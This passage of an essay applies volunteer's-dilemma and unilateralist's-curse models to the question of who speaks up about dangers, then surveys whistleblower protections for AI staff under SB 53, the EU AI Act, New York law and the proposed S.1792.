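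Suppose that N people all agree that a warning is necessary. Each of them loses d for every day without it, and whoever gives it loses c. Someone who waits a little longer loses more from the delay, but avoids losing c if another person speaks. In the symmetric equilibrium, the expected loss and saving from waiting are equal, so the other people must come forward at a combined rate of d/c per day. If c is 10 and d is 1, that rate is 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance each day that one of them speaks.

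In a pair, the one other person must supply the whole of that rate. Both together come forward at a rate of 0.2, so the expected delay is five days. In a group of ten, nine others share the same rate of 0.1 between them, and adding the tenth person raises it only to about 0.11. The expected delay is then nine days. In general,

expected delay = (N − 1)c / (Nd)

Someone who knows she is the only person able to give the warning doesn't wait. With one other person, the expected delay is five days, and it stays below ten however large the group becomes.

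Nobody gains from this waiting. In the group of ten, each person expects to lose 9 through nine days of delay, and has a one in ten chance of being the one who speaks and loses another 10. Her total expected loss is therefore 10, the same as if she had spoken on the first day. The whole group's expected loss is 100, compared with 10 if someone had given the warning immediately.

A long silence does not make anyone more likely to speak. Nobody can recover the days already lost, so after two weeks the choice is the same as it was at the start, and the expected wait is still another nine days. Ten people who all want a warning will still be silent after a month about 4% of the time. An outsider who learned of this might think they had disagreed about the danger or failed to notice it.

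Warnings about dangers to the public can take even longer, because d measures only the harm that delay does to the people who could speak. If delay harms them a tenth as much, so that d is 0.1, the expected delay for ten people rises from nine days to 90, however much the public suffers each day. Altruism shortens the delay. With d back at 1, people who considered the harm of delay to all ten of them would take less than a day on average. If they also minded a colleague's loss from speaking up as much as their own, they would have almost no reason to wait.

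Some changes to this game shorten the delay. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that the delay can vanish if the job is worth doing only until a certain date and everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits. Close to the end, too little time remains to justify the effort, so each person has a last day on which she would still be willing to act. If nobody has acted by the time the others' last days have passed, the person whose last day comes latest will do the job herself. The others know this, so they wait for her as their own last days approach. Since they will wait, she does better to act before then, and the same reasoning carries back to the first day. Other things being equal, the volunteer is the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, the least patience or the longest future in which to enjoy the result. Professors near retirement are therefore less likely than younger colleagues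 to volunteer as head of a university department.

Bilodeau and Slivinski also allow for people who care how the volunteer does the job. A professor may dislike how a colleague would run the department, but her opinion doesn't affect who volunteers as long as she would still rather have the colleague do it than do it herself. By the same logic, someone who expects a colleague to word a warning badly may still leave it to him.

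Differences in cost lead to the same odd result here as in the one-shot game. Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, finds that the people best placed to hold out tend to give in first. If each day of delay costs two people 1 each, and speaking would cost one of them 5 and the other 10, the one with the higher cost speaks first two times out of three. This result requires that they know each other's costs. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, assumed instead that each person knows only her own. People with higher costs then wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost acts first, though she still waits for a time because she doesn't know that her cost is the lowest. Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, describes this choice of volunteer as efficient.

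More realistically, people may not know whether the others are able to act at all. *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* (Kambe, 2019) describes a meeting that needs a volunteer, where some of those present may have a private reason, such as a relative's illness, that rules them out. Nobody else can tell whether they are holding out or unable to help. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which everyone able to volunteer does so within a limited time, and people who lose less by volunteering or are less patient tend to go sooner. Adding a person to the meeting makes it more likely that somebody volunteers at the very start. If nobody does, the rate at which people volunteer never rises afterwards and may fall, so the group may wait a long time for a volunteer.

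A deadline has mixed effects. In Morath's game for two people, if nobody has volunteered by a fixed date, chance decides which of them must do the job. If doing the job is as bad as ten days' delay, nobody volunteers in the last five days, because an even chance of escaping the job is worth a five-day wait. Morath also finds that people may prefer not to learn how hard the job would be for them. When the deadline is near and others can see who has enquired, someone who learns that the job would be easy for him may have to do it.

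All these waiting games assume that people can tell when somebody has acted. Weesie (1994) points out in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* that if they can't, a rational person either volunteers at once or never does. Confidential reports to a regulator may be like this. Colleagues who hear nothing can't tell whether one of them has already reported, so they learn little by waiting another week. Weesie also finds that when people are sufficiently uncertain about each other's costs and benefits, a larger group may be more likely to include someone who acts.

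### Is the equilibrium a guide to conduct?

It is hard to see why anyone should decide whether to raise an alarm at random, with a 16% chance of yes. If the other nine people each volunteer 16% of the time, a selfish tenth person gets the same average result from always volunteering, never volunteering or anything in between, so she has no positive reason to choose 16%. Volunteering for certain guarantees her that result, whatever the others do.

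The waiting game has a similar weakness. *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* (Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon, 2022) shows that equilibria with random waiting times disappear when the costs of waiting vary unpredictably over time and the players would get different payoffs from giving in. The expected delay of nine days is therefore better used to illustrate how people can agree and still stay silent than as a forecast.

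People also volunteer more often than the symmetric equilibrium predicts, so waiting is safer than it would be in equilibrium. In one of Diekmann's tests, with five players and a cost of half the benefit, 16% were predicted to volunteer and 28% did. At the actual rate, the chance that a player's four companions would all hold back was about 27%. A selfish player should then have held back too, since volunteering was worthwhile for her only if that chance was above 50%. An altruist who counted all five people's gains should still have volunteered, because her threshold was 10%.

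To decide whether to step forward, a person needs only a rough idea of how likely everyone else is to hold back and how much the group would lose if they did. She doesn't have to assume that anyone is playing the equilibrium strategy. If her own sacrifice would be small compared with the group's loss, she can reasonably leave the job to the others only if they are very reliable.

This reasoning assumes that one act is enough. A single call brings the repair crew, but a single warning may fail if nobody believes it until a second person confirms it. When a job needs several volunteers, it is an equilibrium for nobody to volunteer, because one person acting alone achieves nothing. Nöldeke and Peña analyze a job that needs six volunteers, where the burden on each is a fifth of what success is worth to her. In groups of up to 22 people, there is an equilibrium in which the job has some chance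 of success, but in larger groups the only symmetric equilibrium is for nobody to try. The reasoning also changes if volunteers can share the burden. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models a case where each volunteer's burden falls steeply as more people join in.

The game also assumes that everyone knows the benefit. An altruist has such a low threshold for acting because she multiplies a guaranteed gain by the number of people who will enjoy it. If the act might do harm instead, she has to multiply the harm in the same way.

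## How the two problems fit into one decision

Anyone who could act alone has to consider whether somebody else will do the job and whether it is worth doing at all. The advice to step forward addresses only the first question, and the advice to hold back addresses only the second. A careful reasoner can settle both questions in one calculation, so she needs neither piece of advice.

Because one person is enough, her decision affects the result only if everyone else holds back. If a colleague acts anyway, it changes only what she herself pays. She should therefore act when

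(1 − q) × E[V given that nobody else acts] > c

Here q is the chance that at least one other person acts. In the volunteer's dilemma formulas above, it was the chance that one person holds back. V is the action's value to everybody, and c is the cost to her of acting. E is the expected value, the average of V's possible values weighted by how likely each is. She calculates it from her own estimate, supposing that all the others hold back.

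The factor 1 − q is the chance that the job depends on her, and her temptation to wait comes entirely from this factor. If everyone knows that the action is worth b, the expected value is b, and the rule becomes (1 − q)b > c, the same test as in the volunteer's dilemma. The expected value also corrects for the curse. It may be negative even though her own estimate is favourable, since colleagues who hold back may have seen something that she missed. If acting costs her nothing, the size of 1 − q stops mattering, and she should act whenever the expected value is positive.

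V and c must be in the same units. A person who cares only about her own share of the benefit should replace V with that share, which makes any cost weigh more heavily.

### How high the bar should be

Suppose five colleagues are each deciding whether to publish a warning. Beforehand, it is equally likely to do good worth 1 (V = +1) or harm of the same size (V = −1). Their errors in estimating V are the same as in the earlier five-person example, with a standard deviation of 1. Each publishes if her estimate is above her bar, T, which for now is the same for all five.

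A person with a bar of 1 publishes a good warning half the time, because her estimate is as likely to be above the true value as below it. She publishes a harmful one only if her error exceeds 2, which happens 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five publishes is therefore 97% (1 − 0.5^5) for a good warning and 11% for a harmful one.

| Everyone's bar | Somebody publishes a good warning | Somebody publishes a harmful warning | Wrong result overall |
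|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 100% | 58% | 29% |
| 1 | 97% | 11% | 7% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.7% | 21% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.02% | 45% |

If publishing costs nothing, the best bar for five people is about 1.14. The group then gets the wrong result 6.6% of the time, by publishing a harmful warning or failing to publish a good one.

Careful bidders do something similar in auctions, where economists call it bid shading. Each bids less than her own estimate, offering only what the item would be worth if hers were the winning bid. Bostrom and colleagues apply the idea to people who can act alone. Each should ask what the action would be worth if she were the most optimistic person in the group and everyone else thought it a bad idea. In their version, V can take any value, following a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same spread. The best bar is then 0.54 for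 two people and 1 for four. The warning example gives the same bars for two and four people, and about 1.5 for ten.

A shared bar is of little use if individuals have a reason to depart from it. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that they have none if they all want the same result, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence and can't communicate, because the best strategy they can share is also a Nash equilibrium. In the example, someone whose estimate is exactly 1.14 will find the warning equally likely to be good or harmful if she supposes that the other four all fell short of that bar. She should publish only if her estimate is higher, so she has no reason to want a different bar.

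Armstrong's proof leaves out the burden on the person who acts. The result still holds if everyone counts the benefit to the whole group, but people who count only their own share will act less often than they would under the best shared strategy, as selfish groups do in the volunteer's dilemma. Armstrong also thinks a group could plausibly do better if its members took different roles, but some divisions of roles, such as letting the tallest person decide, do worse than giving everyone the same threshold for acting.

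### The "rational unilateralists" argument

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* reaches the same correction through a simpler model, in which each person's impression is either favourable or unfavourable. Suppose each of the five has an impression that is right 84% of the time, and everyone with a favourable impression publishes. A person with a favourable impression imagines that the others have all kept quiet. Their four impressions must then have been unfavourable, and with four against one, the chance that the warning is good is below 1%, so she should keep quiet too. Acting on first impressions is therefore not an equilibrium, because anyone who expects the others to do it has a reason not to.

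It doesn't follow that everyone should always keep quiet. If they did, she could learn nothing about the warning from the others' silence and would have only her own impression to go on, which favours publishing. The essay's solution is an equilibrium in which people with favourable impressions publish only some of the time, just often enough that publishing and keeping quiet are equally good. With 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each person with a favourable impression publishes with a probability of about 15%.

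The essay's formulas imply that those 15 people would publish a harmful warning 43% of the time, compared with 99% if they acted on first impressions. They would fail to publish a good one 18% of the time. In very large groups the two rates approach about 42% and 19%, so a harmful warning is no longer certain to be published as the group grows. The essay still calls such people "rather lousy" at the task. A majority vote among the same 15 would make the wrong choice less than 2% of the time.

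Some of this poor performance comes from treating impressions as yes or no. In the five-person example, the equilibrium with random choices gives the wrong result about 20% of the time, three times as often as a bar of 1.14. With a bar, the decision rests with whoever has the strongest evidence, whereas the random choices don't depend on how strong the evidence is. People usually have some sense of that strength, so the bar is a better guide to how well they could do.

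A commenter asked whether the essay proved Bostrom and colleagues' point, since they count allowing for other people's silence as one way to follow the principle of conformity. The essay's author replied that the essay was not a rebuttal. The remaining disagreement is about how people behave, since Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people reason this way and the essay's author suggests that many do.

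The underlying theory comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which models juries that must be unanimous to convict. One vote to acquit is enough to prevent a conviction, so a juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. If she supposes that they do, she may vote to convict too, against her own reading of the evidence. Unanimity can therefore lead to many wrongful convictions, and a larger jury may convict an innocent defendant more often. People who allow for what others must have thought therefore sometimes suppress a correct judgment. In *Volunteer's Uncertainty Dilemma*, Friehe and Tabbach (2018) found a similar problem in a model of emergencies. When bystanders are unsure whether the situation is risky, help may not come even if nobody has an incentive to free-ride.

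The correction changes direction when an action needs several people. If a warning will have an effect only once a colleague confirms it, a person's decision to speak matters only if some colleague would confirm it. A colleague's willingness to do so would be evidence that the warning is worth giving, so she should raise her estimate of its value. Cox's *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods* analyses a similar case, a shared project that is more likely to go ahead when it is valuable. People who overlook this connection contribute too little, again without any free riding, and contributions in Cox's laboratory experiment fell short of the equilibrium.

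### When fear has already raised the bar

Raising everyone's bar from 0 to 1 prevents 47 out of every 100 harmful warnings and loses only 3 out of every 100 good ones. Raising it from 2 to 3 loses 47 out of every 100 good warnings and prevents fewer than one out of every 100 harmful ones. The same extra caution is therefore well worth it among people with nothing to fear, but does far more harm than good among people who are already afraid.

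Fear of retaliation enters the inequality through c, the personal loss from publishing. If c is about 0.5 for each of the five, and all of them follow the rule, their bar rises from 1.14 to about 2. If c is 0.9, the bar rises to about 3. These figures assume that each person weighs her loss against the whole benefit. If she counts only a fifth of the benefit as her own, a c of just 0.1 raises her bar to 2.

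Suppose that people whose bar is already 2 learn about the unilateralist's curse and each raises it to 3 to be more careful. The chance that anyone publishes a good warning drops from 58% to 11%. The principle of conformity calls for only enough restraint to remove the bias, and these people already had that much restraint. Anyone who reads the principle as general advice to be more cautious will overshoot.

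High stakes justify a higher bar, but not as high as one might expect. If a harmful warning did ten times as much damage as a good one did good, the best bar for five people who lose nothing personally by acting would be 1.7. If it did a hundred times as much, the best bar would be about 2.5. Even then, a group that raised its bar to 3 out of fear would publish too little.

### How much to infer from silence

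The bar also determines what a person can learn from her colleagues' silence. With a bar of 0, each colleague stays silent about a harmful warning 84% of the time and about a good one 16% of the time, so one colleague's silence favours "harmful" by 5.3 to 1. Four colleagues' silence, if independent, favours it by about 790 to 1.

With a bar of 3, a colleague stays silent 99.997% of the time if the warning is harmful and 98% of the time if it is good, so silence from four colleagues favours "harmful" by only 1.1 to 1.

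If someone has a private estimate of +1, that estimate alone favours "good" by 7.4 to 1, which makes the warning 88% likely to be good. The table shows how those odds change when she also considers the silence of four colleagues, and how high her estimate would need to be to justify publishing if doing so had no downside for her.

| Four colleagues' bar | Their silence favours "harmful" by | Chance the warning is good, given her estimate of +1 | Her own best bar |
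|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 790 to 1 | 1% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 15 to 1 | 34% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 79% | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 to 1 | 87% | 0.05 |

The more evidence her colleagues need before speaking up, the less she should need herself. She should have overwhelming evidence before speaking up when bold colleagues have kept quiet, but frightened colleagues would probably have kept quiet in any case, so among them she can nearly trust her own judgment.

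Personal cost makes the decision harder, as the full inequality shows. Suppose her colleagues' bar is 2 and she has to decide without knowing what they will do. There is a 56% chance that all four will stay silent, and if they do, the warning's expected value is 0.58. She should therefore publish only if her personal cost is less than the product of the two, 0.32. If instead she knows that all four have considered the matter and finally decided against publishing, q is zero and she should accept a cost of up to 0.58. She then has no reason to wait for someone else to act, but she must still allow for the possibility that her colleagues were right.

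### Unknown bars and shared mistakes

In practice she won't know her colleagues' bars, and even a small doubt about them greatly weakens the inference from silence. Suppose she is 90% sure that all four have a bar of 0, but thinks there is a 10% chance that fear has given them all a bar of 3. Four people with nothing to fear would almost never all keep quiet about a good warning, so their silence is also evidence that they are afraid. It now favours "harmful" by only 6 to 1 instead of 790 to 1, and the chance that the warning is good rises from 1% to 55%.

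Colleagues also have different bars. If one has a bar of 0 and the other three have a bar of 3, their combined silence favours "harmful" by 5.7 to 1, and almost all of that comes from the one who is free to speak. A colleague about to retire therefore deserves more attention than several who depend on the employer. *Efficient Ethical Rules for Volunteer's Dilemmas* examines a related case, in which each person knows only her own cost, and considers which rule people would choose for everybody from behind a "veil of ignorance" (before learning their own cost of acting).

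Silence may also mean that colleagues are still making up their minds. When people can put off an irreversible decision, they can wait and learn from what others do first. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a research review, notes that this can produce too much delay, because whoever moves early gives away information that benefits everyone else. So a week of silence from people who are all watching each other is much weaker evidence than four considered refusals.

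The 790-to-1 figure also depends on the colleagues' errors being independent, which is unlikely if all five have read the same test report. Suppose any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The chance that somebody publishes a harmful warning, with everyone's bar at 0, then falls from 58% to 41%. The silence of four colleagues becomes weaker evidence, favouring "harmful" by about 26 to 1, and someone with an estimate of +1 should give the warning a 22% chance of being good, instead of 1%. Correlated errors therefore weaken both the curse and the argument for deferring to people who kept quiet.

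Correlations this large occur, at least among language models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 language models judge the same claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs. Errors by openly available models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. When one model judged the same item several times, its errors were nearly identical.

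### Can people reason this way?

Experiments suggest that many people can't, at least without help. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) had each participant vote alongside two computers on whether a ball was red or blue. The participant's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, and they were programmed to disagree only if the ball was blue. The best choice was therefore always to vote blue. Between 50% and 80% of participants failed to choose well, depending on how much feedback they got.

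They did much better when they could see the computers' votes first. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), which builds a theory around such results, notes that most people then voted correctly, although their vote counted in exactly the same situation. Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking*, explain this by supposing that people draw conclusions from facts they can see but not from events they only imagine. The explanation also fits auctions, where bidders play more rationally when they can watch their rivals' bids rise than when bids are sealed. *Contingent Reasoning and Dynamic Public Goods Provisions* found more varied reasoning in an experiment on contributions to a shared project. Some people made the full inference, while others could make only part of it or learned more easily from past events than from future or simultaneous ones.

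Colleagues' visible refusals should therefore be easier to learn from than imagined ones. But a refusal doesn't show how confident a colleague would have to be before speaking. A person who readily learns from what she sees may treat four frightened colleagues as if they had been free to speak, and so withhold a warning that is 87% likely to be good.

Practice helps, but it doesn't carry over well to new settings. According to *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), people who repeat the same task usually make the mistake less often, but construction managers with real bidding experience did no better than students in a laboratory auction. Few people get much practice at deciding whether to publish a dangerous secret or warn the public, because they rarely face such decisions.

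Some evidence is more encouraging. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), many participants under a unanimity rule voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The groups' decisions fitted the theory less well. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions in which firms allowed for the winner's curse impressively well, but firms that bid regularly have the practice and staff to work out such corrections, and a lone employee usually has neither.

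An approximate answer may be good enough. Li and Hai compared simple majority voting with thresholds chosen according to how harmful each kind of mistake was. More than four fifths of the improvement came from choosing the threshold this way, even under the false assumption that errors were independent. The rest came from modelling the correlations between errors. Someone deciding whether to act alone could likewise gain a good deal from knowing whether her colleagues' bar is nearer 0 or 3.

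Bostrom and colleagues are less hopeful. They expect the full calculation to be unworkable in most cases, because people at best roughly approximate ideal reasoners and the value of real actions seldom comes as a number. This is one reason they also propose deferring to the group. Deference works better when colleagues report their opinions than when someone has to guess those opinions from their actions, because even a person too frightened to publish can answer honestly in a confidential poll. A majority vote among the five also goes wrong less than half as often as using the best bar.

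## Changing the channels so that less rests on one person

Some lawyers and economists apply the idea behind the confidential poll more widely. They take people's courage and caution as given and try to change the channels for warnings. A channel can affect what the volunteer loses, how many people think giving the warning is someone else's job, or how much harm a mistaken warning does.

### Giving somebody the job

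An organisation can name one person who must report a danger. She may still be mistaken or lose by speaking, but she can no longer tell herself that reporting is a colleague's job. In the waiting game, removing that excuse is enough to end the delay. Diekmann's experiment with pairs of students offers some support, since nearly all the players who clearly had less to lose by volunteering than their partners did volunteer. But the students had little at stake compared with a safety officer, who may risk her career by reporting.

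If colleagues leave the judgment to the named person, the group makes the same mistakes she does, as under the tallest-decides rule. The group does better if colleagues tell her what they have seen and can still report it elsewhere if she does nothing. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy followed this pattern. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to a Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company promised to create a way to take complaints about the officer to the board.

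Lawmakers can also require the company to report. California's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, applies to developers that train AI models with extraordinary amounts of computing power. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An employee then has to volunteer only if the company fails to report. But most of the incidents the law covers involve harm that has already happened. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that companies have no duty to tell the Office about a specific danger that has not yet caused harm. Reporting such a danger still depends on an employee volunteering.

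### Reducing what the volunteer loses

If fear of retaliation has raised the five colleagues' bar to 2, complete protection would lower it to 1.14. The chance that somebody publishes a good warning would then rise from 58% to 95%, and the chance that somebody publishes a harmful one would rise from 0.7% to 8%. If good and harmful warnings are equally common and matter equally, the group gains a great deal, but protection doesn't help anyone catch the additional harmful warnings.

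Finance has the most impressive record of encouraging whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since its programme began in 2012. That is about $5 million each on average, enough to compensate many of them for losing a job. Because the programme pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them, its success is weak evidence that protection alone would work.

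Aviation has protection without such rewards, and the results are less encouraging. US law forbids retaliation against people who report air safety problems. Yet an official investigation prompted by the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett took nearly four years, according to *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025). Another three years passed before he gave a deposition, and he died by suicide on its third day. A remedy that may take seven years does little to reassure someone who is deciding whether to speak. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues recommend letting whistleblowers go to a federal court if the Department of Labor hasn't decided their case within 180 days.

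Retaliation is also hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and gave an unrelated reason that she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that hardly anyone in her position could prove the connection, and that those still at the company will notice. SB 53 makes this easier. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This helps less against the "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" that one AI employee expected in an anonymous survey.

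Confidential advice can reduce the burden on an employee before she commits to reporting. Another employee in the survey knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. A lawyer could have corrected at least part of this misunderstanding, since SEC rules bar companies from stopping people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

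An adviser who understands the technology can also catch mistakes. If an employee averages her estimate with an equally good and independent one, her chance of favouring a harmful warning falls from 16% to 8%. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) set up a service, Third Opinion, to help insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. Withholding that information makes asking safer but limits what the expert can judge.

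### Speaking together

After a second Boeing whistleblower, Joshua Dean, died, ten more employees made their concerns public. Each had seen hazards, but according to Wilson and colleagues they had not known about each other, so none could describe the whole problem and Boeing could more easily dismiss them one by one.

Volunteers could each lose much less when others join in. In the model mentioned earlier, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in 2025, success is worth 1 to each person, and if k people volunteer, each loses c^k. With c at 0.2, a lone whistleblower loses 0.2, each of two loses 0.04, and each of three loses 0.008. So when a colleague is likely to speak, a second person is less needed but would also lose much less by speaking.

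As in the ordinary game, volunteering and holding back must be equally good on average in equilibrium. If q is again the probability that a person holds back, this requires

c(q + (1 − q)c)^(N−1) = q^(N−1)

The left side is a volunteer's expected cost, allowing for others who may join her. The right side is the expected loss from holding back, which equals the chance that nobody else acts. The table compares the result with the ordinary game, in which each volunteer's cost is 0.2 however many others volunteer.

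| Group size | Fixed cost: nobody acts | Falling cost: each volunteers | Falling cost: nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 95% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 13% | 71% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 17% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 20% | 8% | 0.04% |

Each person still volunteers less often in a larger group, but the number of possible volunteers now more than makes up for it. The result depends on the initial cost of acting being fairly low. If c is 0.6, the chance that nobody acts rises from 22% in a pair to 40% in a group of ten. The result also depends on how fast the cost falls. In an earlier model by Weesie and Franzen (1998), volunteers split a fixed cost evenly, and larger groups were still less likely to act.

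Whistleblowers plausibly lose less when more of them come forward, because several people who tell the same story are more credible than one, and a company can't easily punish them all. But the exact formula is partly a mathematical convenience, and nobody has measured whether a second whistleblower cuts the first one's losses by four fifths.

The model's practical example is Psst, a nonprofit that a group of lawyers founded to bring whistleblowers together. Psst can't hold anyone to a promise to come forward, so its members still decide for themselves. But they know they aren't alone. Psst helped write the report that draws this lesson from Boeing, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

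Somebody still has to approach the others first, and may find that she is alone. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a solution in *Information Escrows* (2012), with sexual harassment as a leading example. A victim leaves a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who forwards it only if a set number of other people complain about the same person, so she never has to be the only accuser.

An escrow also restrains the lone optimist, because one person can no longer release anything alone. Suppose the five colleagues use an escrow that sends their warning only if at least two of them submit it.

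| Rule | Good warning gets out | Harmful warning gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish, bar of 2 | 58% | 0.7% |
| Two must match, bar of 2 | 18% | less than 0.01% |
| Two must match, bar of 1 | 81% | 0.5% |
| Two must match, bar of 0 | 99.7% | 18% |

If the escrow did nothing to reduce fear, the bar would stay at 2 and the group would never release most good warnings. If knowing they weren't alone lowered people's bar to 1, the group would release more good warnings than before and slightly fewer harmful ones, which protection from retaliation alone can't achieve. These figures again depend on errors being independent, and the escrow would still match the reports of two people who had misread the same test result.

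Reports of danger are harder to match than reports of harassment. Two complaints about the same manager contain the same name, but two engineers may describe the same danger in different words, or each may have seen only part of it. If only one person knows about the danger, her report will be held indefinitely unless she can set a date for it to be sent to someone even without a match.

### A recipient who can check

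A regulator can investigate a warning before acting on it, so a mistaken report to a regulator usually does much less harm than a mistaken publication. Suppose it does a tenth as much harm, while a good report does as much good as publishing would. If the five colleagues lose nothing personally by speaking up, their best bar then falls from 1.14 to 0.7. They act on 99% of good warnings instead of 95%, and on 20% of harmful ones instead of 8%, but the expected harm still falls by about three quarters. A competent regulator lets an employee be more optimistic, just as later trials do for Armstrong's malaria researcher.

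This works only if the regulator can act on a good report. Since 2 August 2026 the European AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine general-purpose AI models and order companies to reduce risks (the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. California officials have less power. LawAI finds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear way to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken a law.

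### What protects AI staff in December 2026

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report illegal acts, and much dangerous AI development is legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that users could get its new model to carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get round, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. An employee who reported this to the government in mid-2025 could not have been sure that any of it was illegal, or that the law protected her.

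| Rules | Who has protection | Dangers that break no law | Protected recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general labour law | All employees | Not covered | Government agencies, managers and staff who can investigate |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks only | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues |
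| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Not covered | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| S.1792 (a US bill, not yet law) | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | "Substantial and specific" dangers | Government and people inside the company |

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The risk from the imagined company's model might not meet this definition, because a cyberattack that a human directs doesn't count, however large it is. The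 company's false statements might be easier to report, because large developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk and must follow their own published safety frameworks. Any employee, including those who don't work on safety, can report a breach of these duties as a violation of law.

Contractors have no such protection in California, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers. Every large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who do qualify. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform its directors every quarter. LawAI warns that a company may still be able to identify that person, since few people can use the channel and the law doesn't forbid trying to find out who reported. The state can fine companies with revenues above $500 million at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, though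 an employee can also sue for damages.

New York's existing law is broader because it covers contractors as well as employees and protects reports of a substantial and specific danger even when nobody has broken a law. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly. Staff will then also be able to safely report a developer that fails to do either.

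The EU's AI Office has a reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, separate from its general complaints system, according to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*. The Office aims to tell whistleblowers within three months what it has done, or within six in exceptional cases. At first, their main protection was confidentiality. From 2 August 2026, the Whistleblower Directive would also protect them from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

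The Directive covers only reports of breaches, but the AI Act makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a danger may itself be a breach. The employee of the imagined company could therefore have a good case if she worked in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco probably couldn't rely on European law to save her job. The law firm Reed Smith notes that an amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act, so some of its duties can't yet be breached.

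Congress has not yet filled the gap for American staff. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S.1792, would protect people who report federal violations, security weaknesses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. It would also stop companies from removing these rights by contract. The same standard of danger already protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. The imagined employee would very likely qualify, though someone worried about a highly speculative future harm probably would not.

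Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The draft Great American AI Act also includes whistleblower protections. In October 2026 the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for Congress to pass S.1792.

Company policies can also cover dangers that break no law, because a company may promise more than the law requires. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over agreements that restricted what departing staff could say. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes the policy as quite general and short on detail about the protection it offers. Reports under the policy go through the company's legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint became a dispute.

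Anthropic published its own policy about a year later, in addition to the channel for reporting breaches of its scaling policy. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, wants companies to publish figures on how often staff use these channels and what happens as a result. OpenAI had not agreed to do this by late 2025. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the concerns staff report get resolved.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

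Making disclosure easier can also protect harmful disclosures. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law might let a disgruntled employee take a company's technical secrets to a competitor without punishment. The same law might protect someone who published instructions for a weapon while trying to warn people about it. That would be worse than a lost trade secret, which a company can survive, because nobody can recall the instructions once they have spread.

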